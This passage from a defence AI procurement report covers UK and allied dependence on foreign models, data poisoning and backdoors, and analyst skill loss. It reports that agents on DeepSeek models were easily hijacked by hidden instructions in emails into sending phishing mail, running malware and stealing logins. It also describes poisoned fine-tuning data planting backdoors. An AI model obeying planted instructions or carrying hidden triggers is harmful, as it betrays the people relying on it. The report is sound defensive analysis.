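Trump's main requirement on skill and judgement is the training curriculum, which must teach staff to use AI according to the rules and keep them informed about what current models can and can't do. This is worthwhile, but in the West Point experiment, knowing more about AI did not predict who resisted wrong advice. A course on AI also doesn't give an analyst practice at finding vehicles in drone footage without AI. The Banks–Gillibrand bill, as Vincent describes it, deals with suppliers and places no requirements on users.

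Trump also made commanders responsible for lawful use, and his definition of controllability assumes that someone will monitor a system's results and correct them. Staff who have lost the ability to notice errors can't do that work. Yet neither the memorandum nor the reported terms of the bill would require a unit to measure how well its staff work with the AI switched off.

Rapid adoption could make monitoring harder, because analysts would have to learn the weak points of each new model. The Pentagon could offset this by giving users a list of known errors with every new model. If Congress pays for the test range that Trump called for, testers could use it to assess crews as well as software, for example by measuring how long a crew takes to notice that a model has started giving wrong answers.

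## How the United Kingdom and other allies buy models from abroad

Under NSPM-11, American agencies must make sure no company can switch off a model their staff depend on. An ally that buys the same model can't impose that rule on an American company, and the US government can order the company to cut the ally off. In June 2026 British users lost access to two of Anthropic's models after such an order. The United Kingdom is a useful case because its Ministry of Defence (MOD) publishes many of its contract notices and some of its testing plans.

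### What British defence buys

British defence buys much of its AI as part of larger products. In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence gave Palantir a follow-on agreement for data analysis that supports "live operational decision making", according to the ministry's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026). Verdict reported that Google Cloud won a £400 million contract to provide the ministry with a secure cloud. The cloud's British data centres will also run Google's AI, according to *MoD Awards £400 Million Sovereign Cloud Contract to Google*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

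The Defence AI Centre (DAIC), which promotes AI across the armed forces, has bought more direct access to models. The tender database Stotles lists a contract for a managed connection to large language models and a tool that searches defence policy. Lee (2026), in *Defence AI*, describes staff using such models to interpret wargames and sift reconnaissance data. He complains that the ministry has no single approved framework for models, though he works for a security company that would benefit from stricter controls.

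British firms get a share of the work. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that a £900 million framework for decision-support software has 26 suppliers, half of them small or medium-sized British companies. On 2 December the government added a contract for Arondite, a British company that will help the ministry run AI across its systems, including at the front line (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). But a British product can contain a foreign model without the buyer knowing.

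Since April 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence has had a three-month fast-track process for buying software and AI. Contracts worth more than £20 million used to take 6.5 years on average. Thomas (2026) found through a freedom of information request that the ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves staff to verify the AI's output (*UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). If the ministry learned that a model had been giving wrong answers, it would have no central list of the policy papers to recheck.

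### The Model Arena

The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) announced a shared testing platform in *Launching the AI Model Arena* in November 2025. Suppliers enter their models, and the platform runs up to 100 of them at a time on the same defence tasks. It assesses performance, reliability, robustness and security. These are properties of the model, so a good score does not show that staff will notice the model's mistakes.

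In September 2026, for example, the Ministry of Defence opened a competition for software that recognises military objects for a swarm of autonomous drones, according to its *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*. Stage 1, from 16 September to 11 October, tested models on a common dataset. Suppliers who got through spent the second half of October working with military users on more realistic data. A third stage, for suppliers chosen after the second, is due in early 2027.

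This is far better than choosing a supplier from its written proposal, but the winner's score will probably overstate its accuracy. Suppose 100 equally good models each find 80% of vehicles on average, and the test contains 400 vehicles. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best of the 100 will score about 85%. The ministry can correct for this by testing the leaders again on new images and ignoring their first scores.

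DAIC expects the Arena eventually to "deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time. The same announcement describes it as a first filter before fuller testing, which is the safer use. CSIS wants permanent funding for the Arena, secure facilities for classified tests and a set process for comparing a model's Arena results with its later behaviour in service.

Britain's other source of evidence, testing by the UK AI Security Institute, depends on American cooperation. The institute has often tested frontier models before release, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 in September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US testing was complete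 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). British testers could still examine a model once it was on sale, but they would start later and know less about it.

### The contract terms CSIS proposes

The ministry's AI directive, JSP 936, tells buyers to consider access to data, algorithms and models for as long as a system is in use. It also requires them to assess foreign export controls, so that Britain keeps the freedom to maintain and operate its AI. CSIS points out that the ministry's standard contract conditions don't secure any of this, because their drafters had patents, designs and technical documents in mind, and not training data or weights. It proposes new standard clauses:

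| Proposed term | What it would give the ministry |
|---|---|
| Data rights | Specified rights over training, test and operational data, weights and configuration files |
| Escrow | A copy of the data, weights and settings with a neutral third party, for release if the supplier fails or refuses access |
| Step-in rights and a named successor | Permission to take over the service, and a company already identified to run it |
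| Notice period | Time to prepare before the supplier ends or materially changes the service |
| Portability | Export tools and documentation for moving to another supplier |
| Disclosure | The names of the foundation models and components inside a product, and the countries where it runs |

Disclosure is the cheapest of these and arguably the most urgent, since the ministry can't plan for the loss of a model it doesn't know it has. Escrow would help most in a crisis but is the hardest to get. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a pre-2025 brief from the think tank CSIS, judged that developers of closed models were unlikely to let other vendors have their weights. Handing an American model's weights to a British escrow agent could also count as an export, so it might need permission from the US government, whose interference the ministry fears. Whoever ran the model after its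 release would also need suitable servers and engineers.

CSIS wants assurance to continue after delivery. Each contract would set aside money for monitoring and retraining, and name in advance who decides when a model needs retraining. Signs of declining accuracy, user incident reports or a change in the operational environment would prompt that decision.

Small updates would go through a faster approval route than large ones. CSIS counts retraining on fresh operational data for the same task as a small update, and a new architecture or a new kind of mission as a large one. The faster route would spare the ministry a full assessment every month, but an attacker could exploit it, because a "routine" update that draws on reports from the field could contain the fifty or so poisoned examples needed to plant a simple backdoor. The faster route should include a check on where the new data came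 from.

CSIS also wants the ministry to hire outside testers, building on a civilian certification scheme from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government has abolished that department, as TechRadar's *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty* notes, so another part of government would have to take over the scheme.

### How another government can interrupt the service

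On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everybody. Anthropic described the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and objected that the government was reacting to a narrow way of bypassing Fable's safeguards, which produced results that other public models could match.

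Formally, the department had told Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this surprised lawyers because the department treated typing questions to a model over the internet as an export of the model. In three earlier opinions it had said that remote use of software is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An American customer with staff in Canada sued. The order may have been unlawful, but customers lost access to the models before a court could review it.

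Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking for an exemption from the ban on Anthropic's AI. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the whole order (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*).

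The cut-off lasted 18 days and did little damage. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, points out that Fable 5 had been available for only a few days, so few organisations relied on it. Anthropic's older models kept working. A British headquarters whose planning had depended on one of the two models for a year would have faced much more disruption in June.

A better contract would not have prevented this, because a supplier that promises the ministry six months' notice must still obey its own government. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) advises lawyers to review the clauses on export control, compliance with law and force majeure (events outside a party's control). Many such clauses excuse the supplier. The ministry could negotiate a refund and help moving to another model, but it would need a working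 alternative to keep operating.

Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can make American companies hand over data stored anywhere in the world, including in a British data centre. This threatens secrecy more than continuity of service. A foreign court could also stop a service, for example by ordering a supplier to withdraw a model that infringes a competitor's patent. The MOD would not normally be a party to that case.

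A government can put pressure on a supplier without issuing a formal order. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, reports that the satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of Iran at the White House's request. She also warns of a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier slows its service or quietly gives a foreign customer an older model. She gives no example of a supplier doing this to an AI customer, and regular test questions might reveal it if one did. A foreign army has less standing in Washington than Anthropic did, and Gupta takes the Anthropic dispute as a warning that even an American company with a contract and lawyers struggled to resist its own government.

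### Four ways to get a model

| Option | Capability | Cost | What Britain can inspect | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent a US model | Highest, with new versions first | Low at the start, rising with use | Answers and the supplier's documents | The supplier or the US government can end access within hours |
| Host a US model in Britain | High, but updates may arrive later | Secure data centre plus licence | Answers and usually logs, rarely weights | An installed copy may keep running; updates can stop |
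| Run open weights | Usually behind the best closed models, but enough for many tasks | Servers and engineers, usually with little or no licence fee | Weights and all activity, rarely the training data | Nobody can recall the copy, and nobody has to repair it |
| Build a national model | Depends on funding; probably behind the frontier | Highest | Potentially everything, including training data | No foreign owner, though the chips are foreign |

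Renting a model is cheapest for light use. Suppose a rented model costs £5 per million tokens and each question uses 3,000 tokens, including retrieved documents. Suppose also that servers and engineers for an open-weight model cost £1.5 million a year, regardless of use. The two options cost the same at 100 million questions a year, or about four per working day for each of 100,000 staff. These prices are invented, but in general a small unit saves money by renting, while a whole ministry may not.

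Hosting in Britain, as in the Google contract, keeps the data and machines under British physical control. techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* argues that control over the AI requires the ability to check independently what the system does, which hosting alone does not provide. The arrangement also has a legal weakness. Google is to recruit a British team to manage the service, according to the Particle.news summary. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from its models, so a similar order could stop Google's British engineers from working on its models, and the software might then keep running with nobody allowed to maintain it.

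A national model would give Britain the most control if it were good enough. The government's science advisers have recommended exploring a publicly governed British model while keeping access to the most advanced foreign ones (Cyprus Mail, *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty*, 2026). The British company Cosine is developing a model with government support, according to techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government*, which a supplier wrote. Cosine's chief executive told IT Brief UK that the company would train the model entirely in Britain and offer it for networks with no outside connection.

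Money is the main obstacle to building a British model. Britain's AI sovereignty plan is worth £1.1 billion (SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*) and covers much more than one model. Leading companies had already spent tens of billions of dollars on frontier models by the time of CSIS's earlier brief. A British model will therefore probably be weaker than the best American ones. That is acceptable for summarising maintenance reports but could be dangerous in cyber defence if an opponent has a better model.

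France has an established domestic developer, Mistral. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the company, whose models the forces can run on infrastructure that France controls. An American export order would give the US government less direct control over Mistral than over Anthropic. But the French forces still depend on one company, and the ministry could also end up in a dispute with it over terms.

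Australian experts disagree about whether their country needs a national AI model. In The Nightly's *Sovereign Artificial Intelligence*, the AI adviser Simon Kriss warns that without one Australia risks espionage, sabotage and dependence on other countries' values. Geoff Webb of Monash University thinks Australia can do without a fully domestic system, and would first build the skills and infrastructure to understand, control and adapt AI.

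Gupta is sceptical of national models because they run on foreign chips. South Korea's, for instance, uses chips from the American company Nvidia. She is right that this is still dependence, but a cutoff would take longer to have an effect. If Washington stopped chip sales tomorrow, the chips already in British data centres would keep working for years, whereas a supplier can cut off access to a rented model the same day.

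### The case for and against open weights

The strongest argument for open weights is that neither the developer nor its government can take back a published copy. An export ban could still stop the developer from publishing the next version, so British users would slowly fall behind.

CSIS's earlier brief notes that only the developer can retrain a closed model's weights, whereas a ministry using an open model can invite several companies to bid for the work and replace a bad contractor without replacing the model. The brief compares this to a helicopter purchase in which the US Army turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper, partly because it did not give the Army enough of the technical data that other firms would need for repairs.

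Being able to inspect a model is a weaker argument for having its weights than it first seems. Testers with the weights can measure activity inside the model and try millions of inputs in private, but they could still miss a backdoor with a well-chosen trigger. This is a reason to expect only modest results from inspection, but not to prefer closed models, which testers can examine even less.

The drawbacks of self-reliance are more serious. When researchers find a new way to trick a rented model, the supplier can add a filter for all its customers that evening. An armed force that runs open weights has to learn of the problem, write and test its own filter, and install it on every machine, including laptops that have been in the field for a month. It also has to guard against its own staff or contractors altering the model. A ministry short of AI specialists, as Parliament's Defence Committee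 found the MOD to be in 2025, could end up with a model that no one can withdraw but that isn't being maintained.

Open-weight models therefore make most sense as a reserve. The ministry could rent the best available model for daily work and keep a tested open-weight model on its own servers, which staff would use often enough to know its faults. If the rented service stopped, work would continue, though more slowly or to a lower standard. The reserve would cost money every year and would be an obvious target for budget cuts as long as nobody had needed it.

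### Chinese models and the DeepSeek evaluation

Some of the best-known open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, are Chinese. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

The most important result for a military user concerns agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. An army that let agents running on these models read outside messages would be exposed to hijacking by anyone who could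 send it one, not just by China.

R1-0528 also complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters a good deal to the public but less to an army, because staff asking for malware is seldom its main worry. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models, which should rule them out for an analyst writing about Taiwan. They also did worse on software and cyber tasks, and one American model performed similarly overall at 35% lower cost.

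None of this is evidence of sabotage, because rushed or underfunded safety training would produce agents that are easy to hijack, and Chinese censorship rules would produce the political slant without any plan to harm foreign armies. A saboteur would more likely plant a backdoor, which CAISI's benchmarks were not designed to find and so can't rule out.

Testers could look for sabotage by giving a model the same programming task many times, telling it sometimes that the code is for a bank and sometimes that it is for the British Army, and counting the security flaws. More flaws in the army's code would be a good reason to reject the model, but they would not prove intent, because models pick up odd associations from their training data. To show sabotage, investigators would probably need evidence from inside the company, such as instructions to engineers or the poisoned data itself.

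CAISI also has an interest in the outcome, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry and in 2026 cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and British testers can repeat them because the weights are public. They should, because DeepSeek has since released newer models, and the 2025 scores are little guide to those.

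Australia's government ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices in February 2025, before the evaluation. It cited the amount of data DeepSeek collects and the risk that a foreign government could demand it, rather than a flaw hidden in the weights. Running the weights on a disconnected Australian server would largely address that concern, but not the hijacking results. The same concern applies to a rented American model, because the CLOUD Act gives the US government a legal route to its users' data. Australia accepts that risk from an ally but not from China, which reflects its view of the two governments more than of their models.

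## A risk assessment that covers all three risks

Each of the three risks can make the others worse, so a defence ministry could negotiate a good contract, test the model and train its staff, and still underestimate the danger. For example, analysts who have lost skill miss more of a tampered model's errors and take longer to recover when a supplier withdraws. In May 2025 the European Defence Agency, an EU body that helps member states cooperate on military equipment, published a method for assessing AI that touches on all three risks but mostly treats them separately.

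### The European Defence Agency's method

Specialists from defence ministries, arms companies and universities wrote the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025). They offer it as "food for thought", so governments don't have to follow it. The EU's AI Act excludes military uses.

Under this method, the buyer assesses the risks before the critical design review, when it approves the detailed design. It links each risk to one or more of 45 measurable properties, such as robustness or availability. The developer then builds a countermeasure into the design, trials show how well it works, and officials decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. To measure robustness, the European Defence Agency suggests simulating attacks, introducing errors on purpose, and recording delays, errors and deviations.

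A risk assessment can start from the European Defence Agency's *Risk Assessment Guideline for AI-Based Systems Annex* (2025), which lists 19 risks, from badly chosen test data to hardware failure. Nearly every entry gives the possible damage, the properties to measure and some countermeasures. For example, a model may start to misrecognise objects because the world has changed since its training, and the countermeasure is to monitor and retrain it. But the annex has no scale for how likely or how serious a risk is, so an assessor could fill in identical entries for a tool that tidies memos and one that proposes targets.

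The method's best feature is that engineers test a model twice, first on the computers where they developed it and again on the hardware that will run it in service. The working group also wants rules for compression. The second test would help against the quantization backdoors that Dardini and colleagues studied, provided it included the dangerous inputs.

The method is less useful for models built by someone else. The agency recommends countering poisoning by verifying where the training data came from and removing malicious samples, but the buyer of a foundation model rarely has that data. It also recommends measuring explainability and reliability, but ordinary reliability tests would probably miss a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted in Pythia.

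The agency uses "oracle attacks" to cover both replacing an entire model and trying to extract secrets by questioning one, though the two need different defences. It warns that such attacks might let an enemy degrade performance when it chooses, and recommends monitoring and more frequent updates, among other measures. It doesn't mention the simplest check for a replaced model, comparing the file's hash with that of the original. More frequent updates also give an intruder more chances to insert an altered file.

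The agency recognises that people who rely on AI may lose skills they need when it fails, and it recommends continuous training with and without the system. In one of its fictional examples, a pilot gets out of practice because an AI flies the approach to landing, and can't take over safely when wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) makes the AI switch off. But the only property the annex lists for measuring skill loss is transparency, or how well people are informed about the system, so an autopilot with perfect documentation would score well even if the pilot's flying got worse.

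The annex has no entry for a supplier that withdraws. The main paper covers this under sovereignty, using a list of 15 hazards from a European defence project called EICACS. The list includes dependence on foreign technology and the failure of a single critical supplier. Under the project's approach, a buyer could still accept foreign technology if, for example, an independent monitor could detect unintended behaviour. This is a reasonable precaution against tampering, but a monitor can't keep a model running after the supplier or its government cuts off access.

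### What two other methods add

The supply-chain report by Plexal and GCSCC fills some of these gaps. It divides an AI system into five layers: hardware, computing infrastructure, the AI core (data, algorithm and model), deployment, and the connections to users and other software. An assessor can check who controls each layer. Plexal and GCSCC also identify 11 "grey zones" where control or responsibility is unclear, such as outsourced data labelling, models rented over the internet, and staff using unapproved AI tools.

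Their case studies trace a fault from the company where it enters to the people it reaches. In one, an attacker poisons the fine-tuning data, which puts a backdoor in a model that may already have passed its safety checks. One defence they suggest is to block known triggers, which works only after somebody has found the trigger.

Plexal and GCSCC include outages and failed dependencies among their risks but, like the agency, they give no scale for likelihood or severity. They list human review as part of the user-facing layer but don't suggest how to measure whether reviewers can still catch a mistake.

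Thapa and colleagues come closest to connecting the three risks. In their example from an electricity grid, an attacker corrupts a source that an AI assistant consults, such as a manual. The assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible action, and an operator with too many alarms and too little time accepts it. Other tools reuse the same wrong information, which delays the repair. Thapa and colleagues argue that splitting this event into attack types, such as data poisoning and operator deception, would fail to explain how it grew. However, their analysis is qualitative, so a commander couldn't use it to judge how much worse the combination is than any single fault.

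| | European Defence Agency | Plexal and GCSCC | What a buyer still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier withdraws | Hazards in the main paper, no entry in the annex | Outages and failed dependencies | A timed test of working without the supplier |
| Poisoned data | Check the data's origin and clean it | Component lists, monitoring, blocking known triggers | Ways to limit harm when it can't see the data |
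| Altered model | Test on the final hardware and monitor in service | Cryptographic checks and audits | Repeated tests of the exact version in use |
| Users lose skill | Train with and without AI | No entry | A measure of people's performance |
| Likelihood and severity | No scale in the annex | No scale | A scale that fits its own missions |

### An invented intelligence assistant

Suppose a divisional headquarters uses an AI assistant to summarise intelligence reports. A foreign company trained the model, and a contractor added an adapter trained on old reports. The contractor runs the assistant on the ministry's servers under a licence that the foreign company can end. The figures in this example are illustrative.

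The intelligence section receives 300 reports a day. Ten analysts used to read 30 each. Since the section began using the assistant, four analysts have moved to other jobs. The remaining six read its summaries and open the original reports only when something looks odd.

| | Supplier withdraws | Someone tampers with the assistant | Analysts lose skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | A contract dispute, an export order or bankruptcy | A poisoned adapter, an altered file or false documents in the database | Months of reading summaries instead of reports |
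| Warning signs | Arguments over terms, late updates, new export rules | A changed hash, wrong answers to test questions | Analysts open fewer originals and correct fewer summaries |
| Time to detection | Minutes or hours after access stops | A day for a changed file if staff check daily; months or never for a secret trigger | Up to six months, if the section tests its analysts twice a year |
| Consequence | No morning summary | A plausible falsehood reaches the commander | More errors of every kind reach the commander |
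| Fallback | A second model, or analysts reading the most urgent reports | An earlier version from before the tampering, or the original reports | Analysts read the originals first until their scores recover |
| Responsible person | The programme manager | The system's security officer | The head of the intelligence section |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. If analysts correct fewer summaries, the model may have improved or the analysts may have stopped checking them. The head of the section can find out by inserting known errors into the summaries and counting how many the analysts catch.

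The analysts are also only a partial fallback if the model is withdrawn, because six of them can read 180 reports a day, or 60% of the total, however skilled they are. An assessor therefore has to check how many posts the headquarters has cut as well as how much skill its people have kept.

Each risk has a responsible person, but somebody also needs the authority to switch the assistant off. Otherwise, when a strange error appears, the contractor may blame the analysts and the analysts may blame the model, while everyone keeps using it. In this headquarters, the chief of staff could hold that authority.

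Thapa and colleagues recommend measuring how long people take to contain an incident, not just how long they take to detect it. Suppose an analyst notices at 8 a.m. that a summary has swapped the attacker and the defender. The security officer confirms by noon that the file has changed, and the chief of staff has the assistant switched off at 2 p.m. Someone then has to recheck every summary since the last reliable test. If the section tests the assistant weekly, that could be 2,100 summaries. At ten minutes per summary, six analysts would need more than seven eight-hour days. With daily tests, they would have at most about 300 to recheck, which would take about a day.

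This saving depends on whether the test can detect the fault. If the assistant had a backdoor with a secret trigger, it might have passed every daily test, and the analysts would have to go back to the day the contractor installed that version.

### How the risks multiply

A simple formula shows how the model's faults and the analysts' skill combine:

expected loss = chance of a corrupted output × chance that staff miss it × harm if missed

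A corrupted output here means a summary with a serious error, whether an attacker planted it or the model made a mistake. Suppose one summary in 1,000 is corrupted, and each missed error wastes ten hours of drone flights on average. Over 100 days, the assistant produces 30,000 summaries, of which 30 are corrupted. Analysts who notice 80% of them miss six, which wastes 60 flight hours. If their skills fade and they notice only 50%, they miss 15, which wastes 150 hours. The expected loss is then 2.5 times as large, although the model is unchanged.

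A better model can hide this deterioration. If the supplier's next version makes 40% fewer serious errors, tests of the model should show an improvement. But if analysts have gone from missing 20% of errors to missing 50%, the expected loss will be 1.5 times its starting level (0.6 × 2.5). The new version would have to make 60% fewer serious errors to offset the lost skill.

Lost skill matters even more when someone has planted a backdoor, because noticing one error can end the attack. Suppose a backdoor corrupts one summary every ten days, and the section switches the assistant off the first time an analyst catches one. If analysts notice a share *d* of corrupted summaries, the average number they miss before that first catch is:

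(1 − *d*) / *d*

Analysts who catch 80% of errors miss an average of 0.25 before their first catch, and those who catch 50% miss an average of 1. The average time until the first catch rises from 12.5 days to 20. These figures are optimistic, since an analyst may take the first error they catch for an ordinary slip and keep using the assistant.

An attacker would also choose errors that are hard to notice. Analysts who catch 80% of garbled place names might catch only 30% of slightly wrong troop numbers, so the assessor should estimate the chance of a miss separately for each kind of error.

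A similar formula works for withdrawal:

expected loss = chance of withdrawal × days without an adequate brief × harm per day

Suppose the chance of losing the supplier in a given year is 10%, and each day without an adequate brief wastes 20 flight hours. Analysts who have kept in practice need five days to organise a shorter brief that the commander can work with, so the expected loss is 10 flight hours a year (0.1 × 5 × 20). If the analysts have to retrain and the brief takes 30 days, the expected loss rises to 60 hours, although the supplier is no more likely to withdraw. If nobody in the section can teach the work any more, the section has to wait 90 days for a new assistant, and the expected loss is 180 hours.

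Losing a supplier can also make errors more likely. A headquarters may rush to install a replacement with little testing. Suppose the replacement makes twice as many serious errors, and the analysts, who don't yet know its weak points, notice 50% of them instead of 80%. The share they miss rises from 20% to 50%, which is 2.5 times as high, so the expected loss from errors is five times what it was before (2 × 2.5).

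Tampering can also leave the section without an assistant. When someone finds a backdoor, the safe response is to switch the assistant off, so the section needs the same fallback it would need if the supplier withdrew. A commander without a fallback will be tempted to keep using a suspect model.

An average can also hide the worst cases. Most missed errors might only waste a flight, while one in a thousand sends a patrol into an ambush. The assessor should record the worst plausible harm separately, because a commander may refuse to risk it even if the average harm is low.

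### Why the real probabilities are poorly known

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often foreign intelligence services tamper with military AI models. Armed forces rarely publish such incidents, and a successful backdoor may never be discovered. Laboratory studies can't provide the figure because researchers plant the backdoors themselves, so their results measure the effects of a successful attack but not how often attacks succeed.

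Thapa and colleagues classified 157 sources under new capabilities for attack and defence but only 23 under faults that spread between systems. They caution that these counts measure how much public evidence exists, not how often incidents happen or how much they matter.

Past frequencies are also a weak guide because attackers adapt. An intelligence service may try harder to corrupt an assistant once a general starts to rely on it, whereas a lorry's engine is no more likely to fail when the cargo is important.

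Withdrawals are easier to notice, but their frequency is hard to estimate. In the survey by Plexal and GCSCC, 28% of the 18 respondents, or about five people, had changed suppliers because of concerns about trust or compliance. That is a small number, and they presumably chose to change, so the result is weak evidence of how likely a customer is to be cut off without warning.

The share of errors that people miss ranges from about 8% among the West Point cadets to about 80% in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. An assessor who applied one of these figures to an intelligence section could be wrong by a factor of ten.

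Testing helps, but it cannot rule out rare serious errors. If the assistant produces 1,000 test summaries without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a section that handles 300 reports a day would get almost one serious error a day. This upper limit applies only to reports like those in the test.

The formula is still useful for comparisons. If the chance of a corrupted summary could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the expected loss is uncertain by a factor of 100. But if the share of errors noticed falls from 80% to 50%, the expected loss is multiplied by 2.5 wherever the chance lies in that range. The headquarters can measure that share without knowing what a foreign intelligence service is planning.

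### What the assessor has to collect

The assessment should include an **inventory of shared components** that covers the base model, adapter, document database, host, software libraries and update channel, and names the other military systems that use each one. For example, the assessor might discover that the headquarters' backup assistant has a different brand name but runs on the same base model as the main assistant, so a fault in that model would disable both. The inventory should also cover unapproved tools, since analysts who paste reports into a public chatbot have created a dependency that does not appear in any contract.

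**Tests of the deployed version.** The security officer records the hash of the file in use, its settings and its standing instructions, then runs the test questions on that exact combination. The test set should include reversed identities, wrong dates and missing warnings. The supplier's incident reports may also lead to new tests.

In a **timed supplier-replacement exercise**, one team works as if the assistant were no longer available. The team uses yesterday's reports so that the commander still gets today's brief. The assessor times how long the team takes to produce an adequate brief by hand, and then how long it takes to connect a second supplier's model and produce a brief with it. Security approval takes too long to include in the exercise, so the assessor can use the time the last real approval took.

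The assessment needs two separate, repeated measures of analysts' performance: how well they work with the assistant switched off, and what share of its errors they notice when it is on. The first shows whether the fallback will work, and the second goes into the expected-loss formula. An analyst could do well on one and badly on the other, for instance by reading originals expertly but skimming summaries.

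The section head can measure how many errors analysts notice by planting 40 in summaries over a few weeks. She keeps a list of them and removes any that the analysts miss before the summaries reach the commander. If she plants 40 errors in each of two tests, she has an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 50% in the share that analysts notice.

The headquarters should agree on the conditions for stopping use of the assistant in advance, when nobody is under pressure to produce a brief. It could switch the assistant off immediately if there is an unexplained change to the file. If analysts catch fewer than 28 of the 40 planted errors, they could go back to reading the originals first until they pass another test.

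This threshold is fairly reliable. If analysts still notice 80% of errors, they would score below 28 by chance only about 4% of the time. If they now notice only 50%, they would score below 28 about 99% of the time. A higher threshold would detect smaller declines but cause more false alarms.

### Is it worth the delay?

An assessment this thorough takes time, and staff lack a useful tool until it is finished. Suppose the division loses five flight hours for every day without the assistant because analysts working by hand overlook useful reports. It would then lose 150 flight hours during a 30-day assessment, as many as it would lose in 100 days from errors missed by out-of-practice analysts. No assessment would prevent all of those errors.

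The European Defence Agency gives a more urgent example, in which an enemy covers its anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight and the AI on a fighter aircraft can no longer recognise them. Engineers could retrain the model before the next mission, but they couldn't repeat a full qualification by then. If one were required, the pilot would have to fly with the old model, which can't recognise the batteries. The agency wants engineers and certifying authorities to agree in advance on how to balance safety against the needs of the mission.

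This is a strong argument against completing every test before anyone may use a tool, but a much weaker one against the assessment itself, because the headquarters can collect most of the evidence while people are working. The intelligence section could run the assistant alongside normal reading for a month before moving any analysts to other jobs. The analysts would get some benefit from it straight away, and the assessor could compare its summaries with theirs.

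For urgent updates, engineers can rely more on runtime assurance, which means monitoring a system in service and responding automatically to faults, for example by switching to a backup. In the missile example, they could test the retrained model overnight on a few hundred images and keep the old one running beside it. The pilot would get a warning whenever the two disagreed. This wouldn't catch a fault that both versions share, but it takes hours instead of weeks.

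The amount of work should also depend on what could go wrong and whether anyone could undo it:

| Use | Before people rely on it | While they use it |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying memos | List the components and run a short standard test | Spot-check the results and repeat the test after updates |
| Summarising intelligence | Also test the exact version, measure unaided performance and run the tool alongside normal reading | Ask test questions daily, plant errors and practise without the supplier twice a year |
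| Proposing targets | Also bring in independent testers and prove that the fallback works | Stop at any unexplained change and retest the crew with each new version |

Most of the checking for a memo tool could take less than a day, and every office that uses the same version could rely on one result. Checking a targeting tool could take months, but that delay is easier to justify because a mistaken strike can't be undone.

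The right level of checking can change when people use the same tool for different work. If an officer starts pasting intelligence reports into the memo tool because it is quicker, only a few spot checks for bad grammar protect the resulting intelligence brief. To catch this, the assessor could read a sample of users' requests every few months and move the tool to a higher level of checking when its use has changed.
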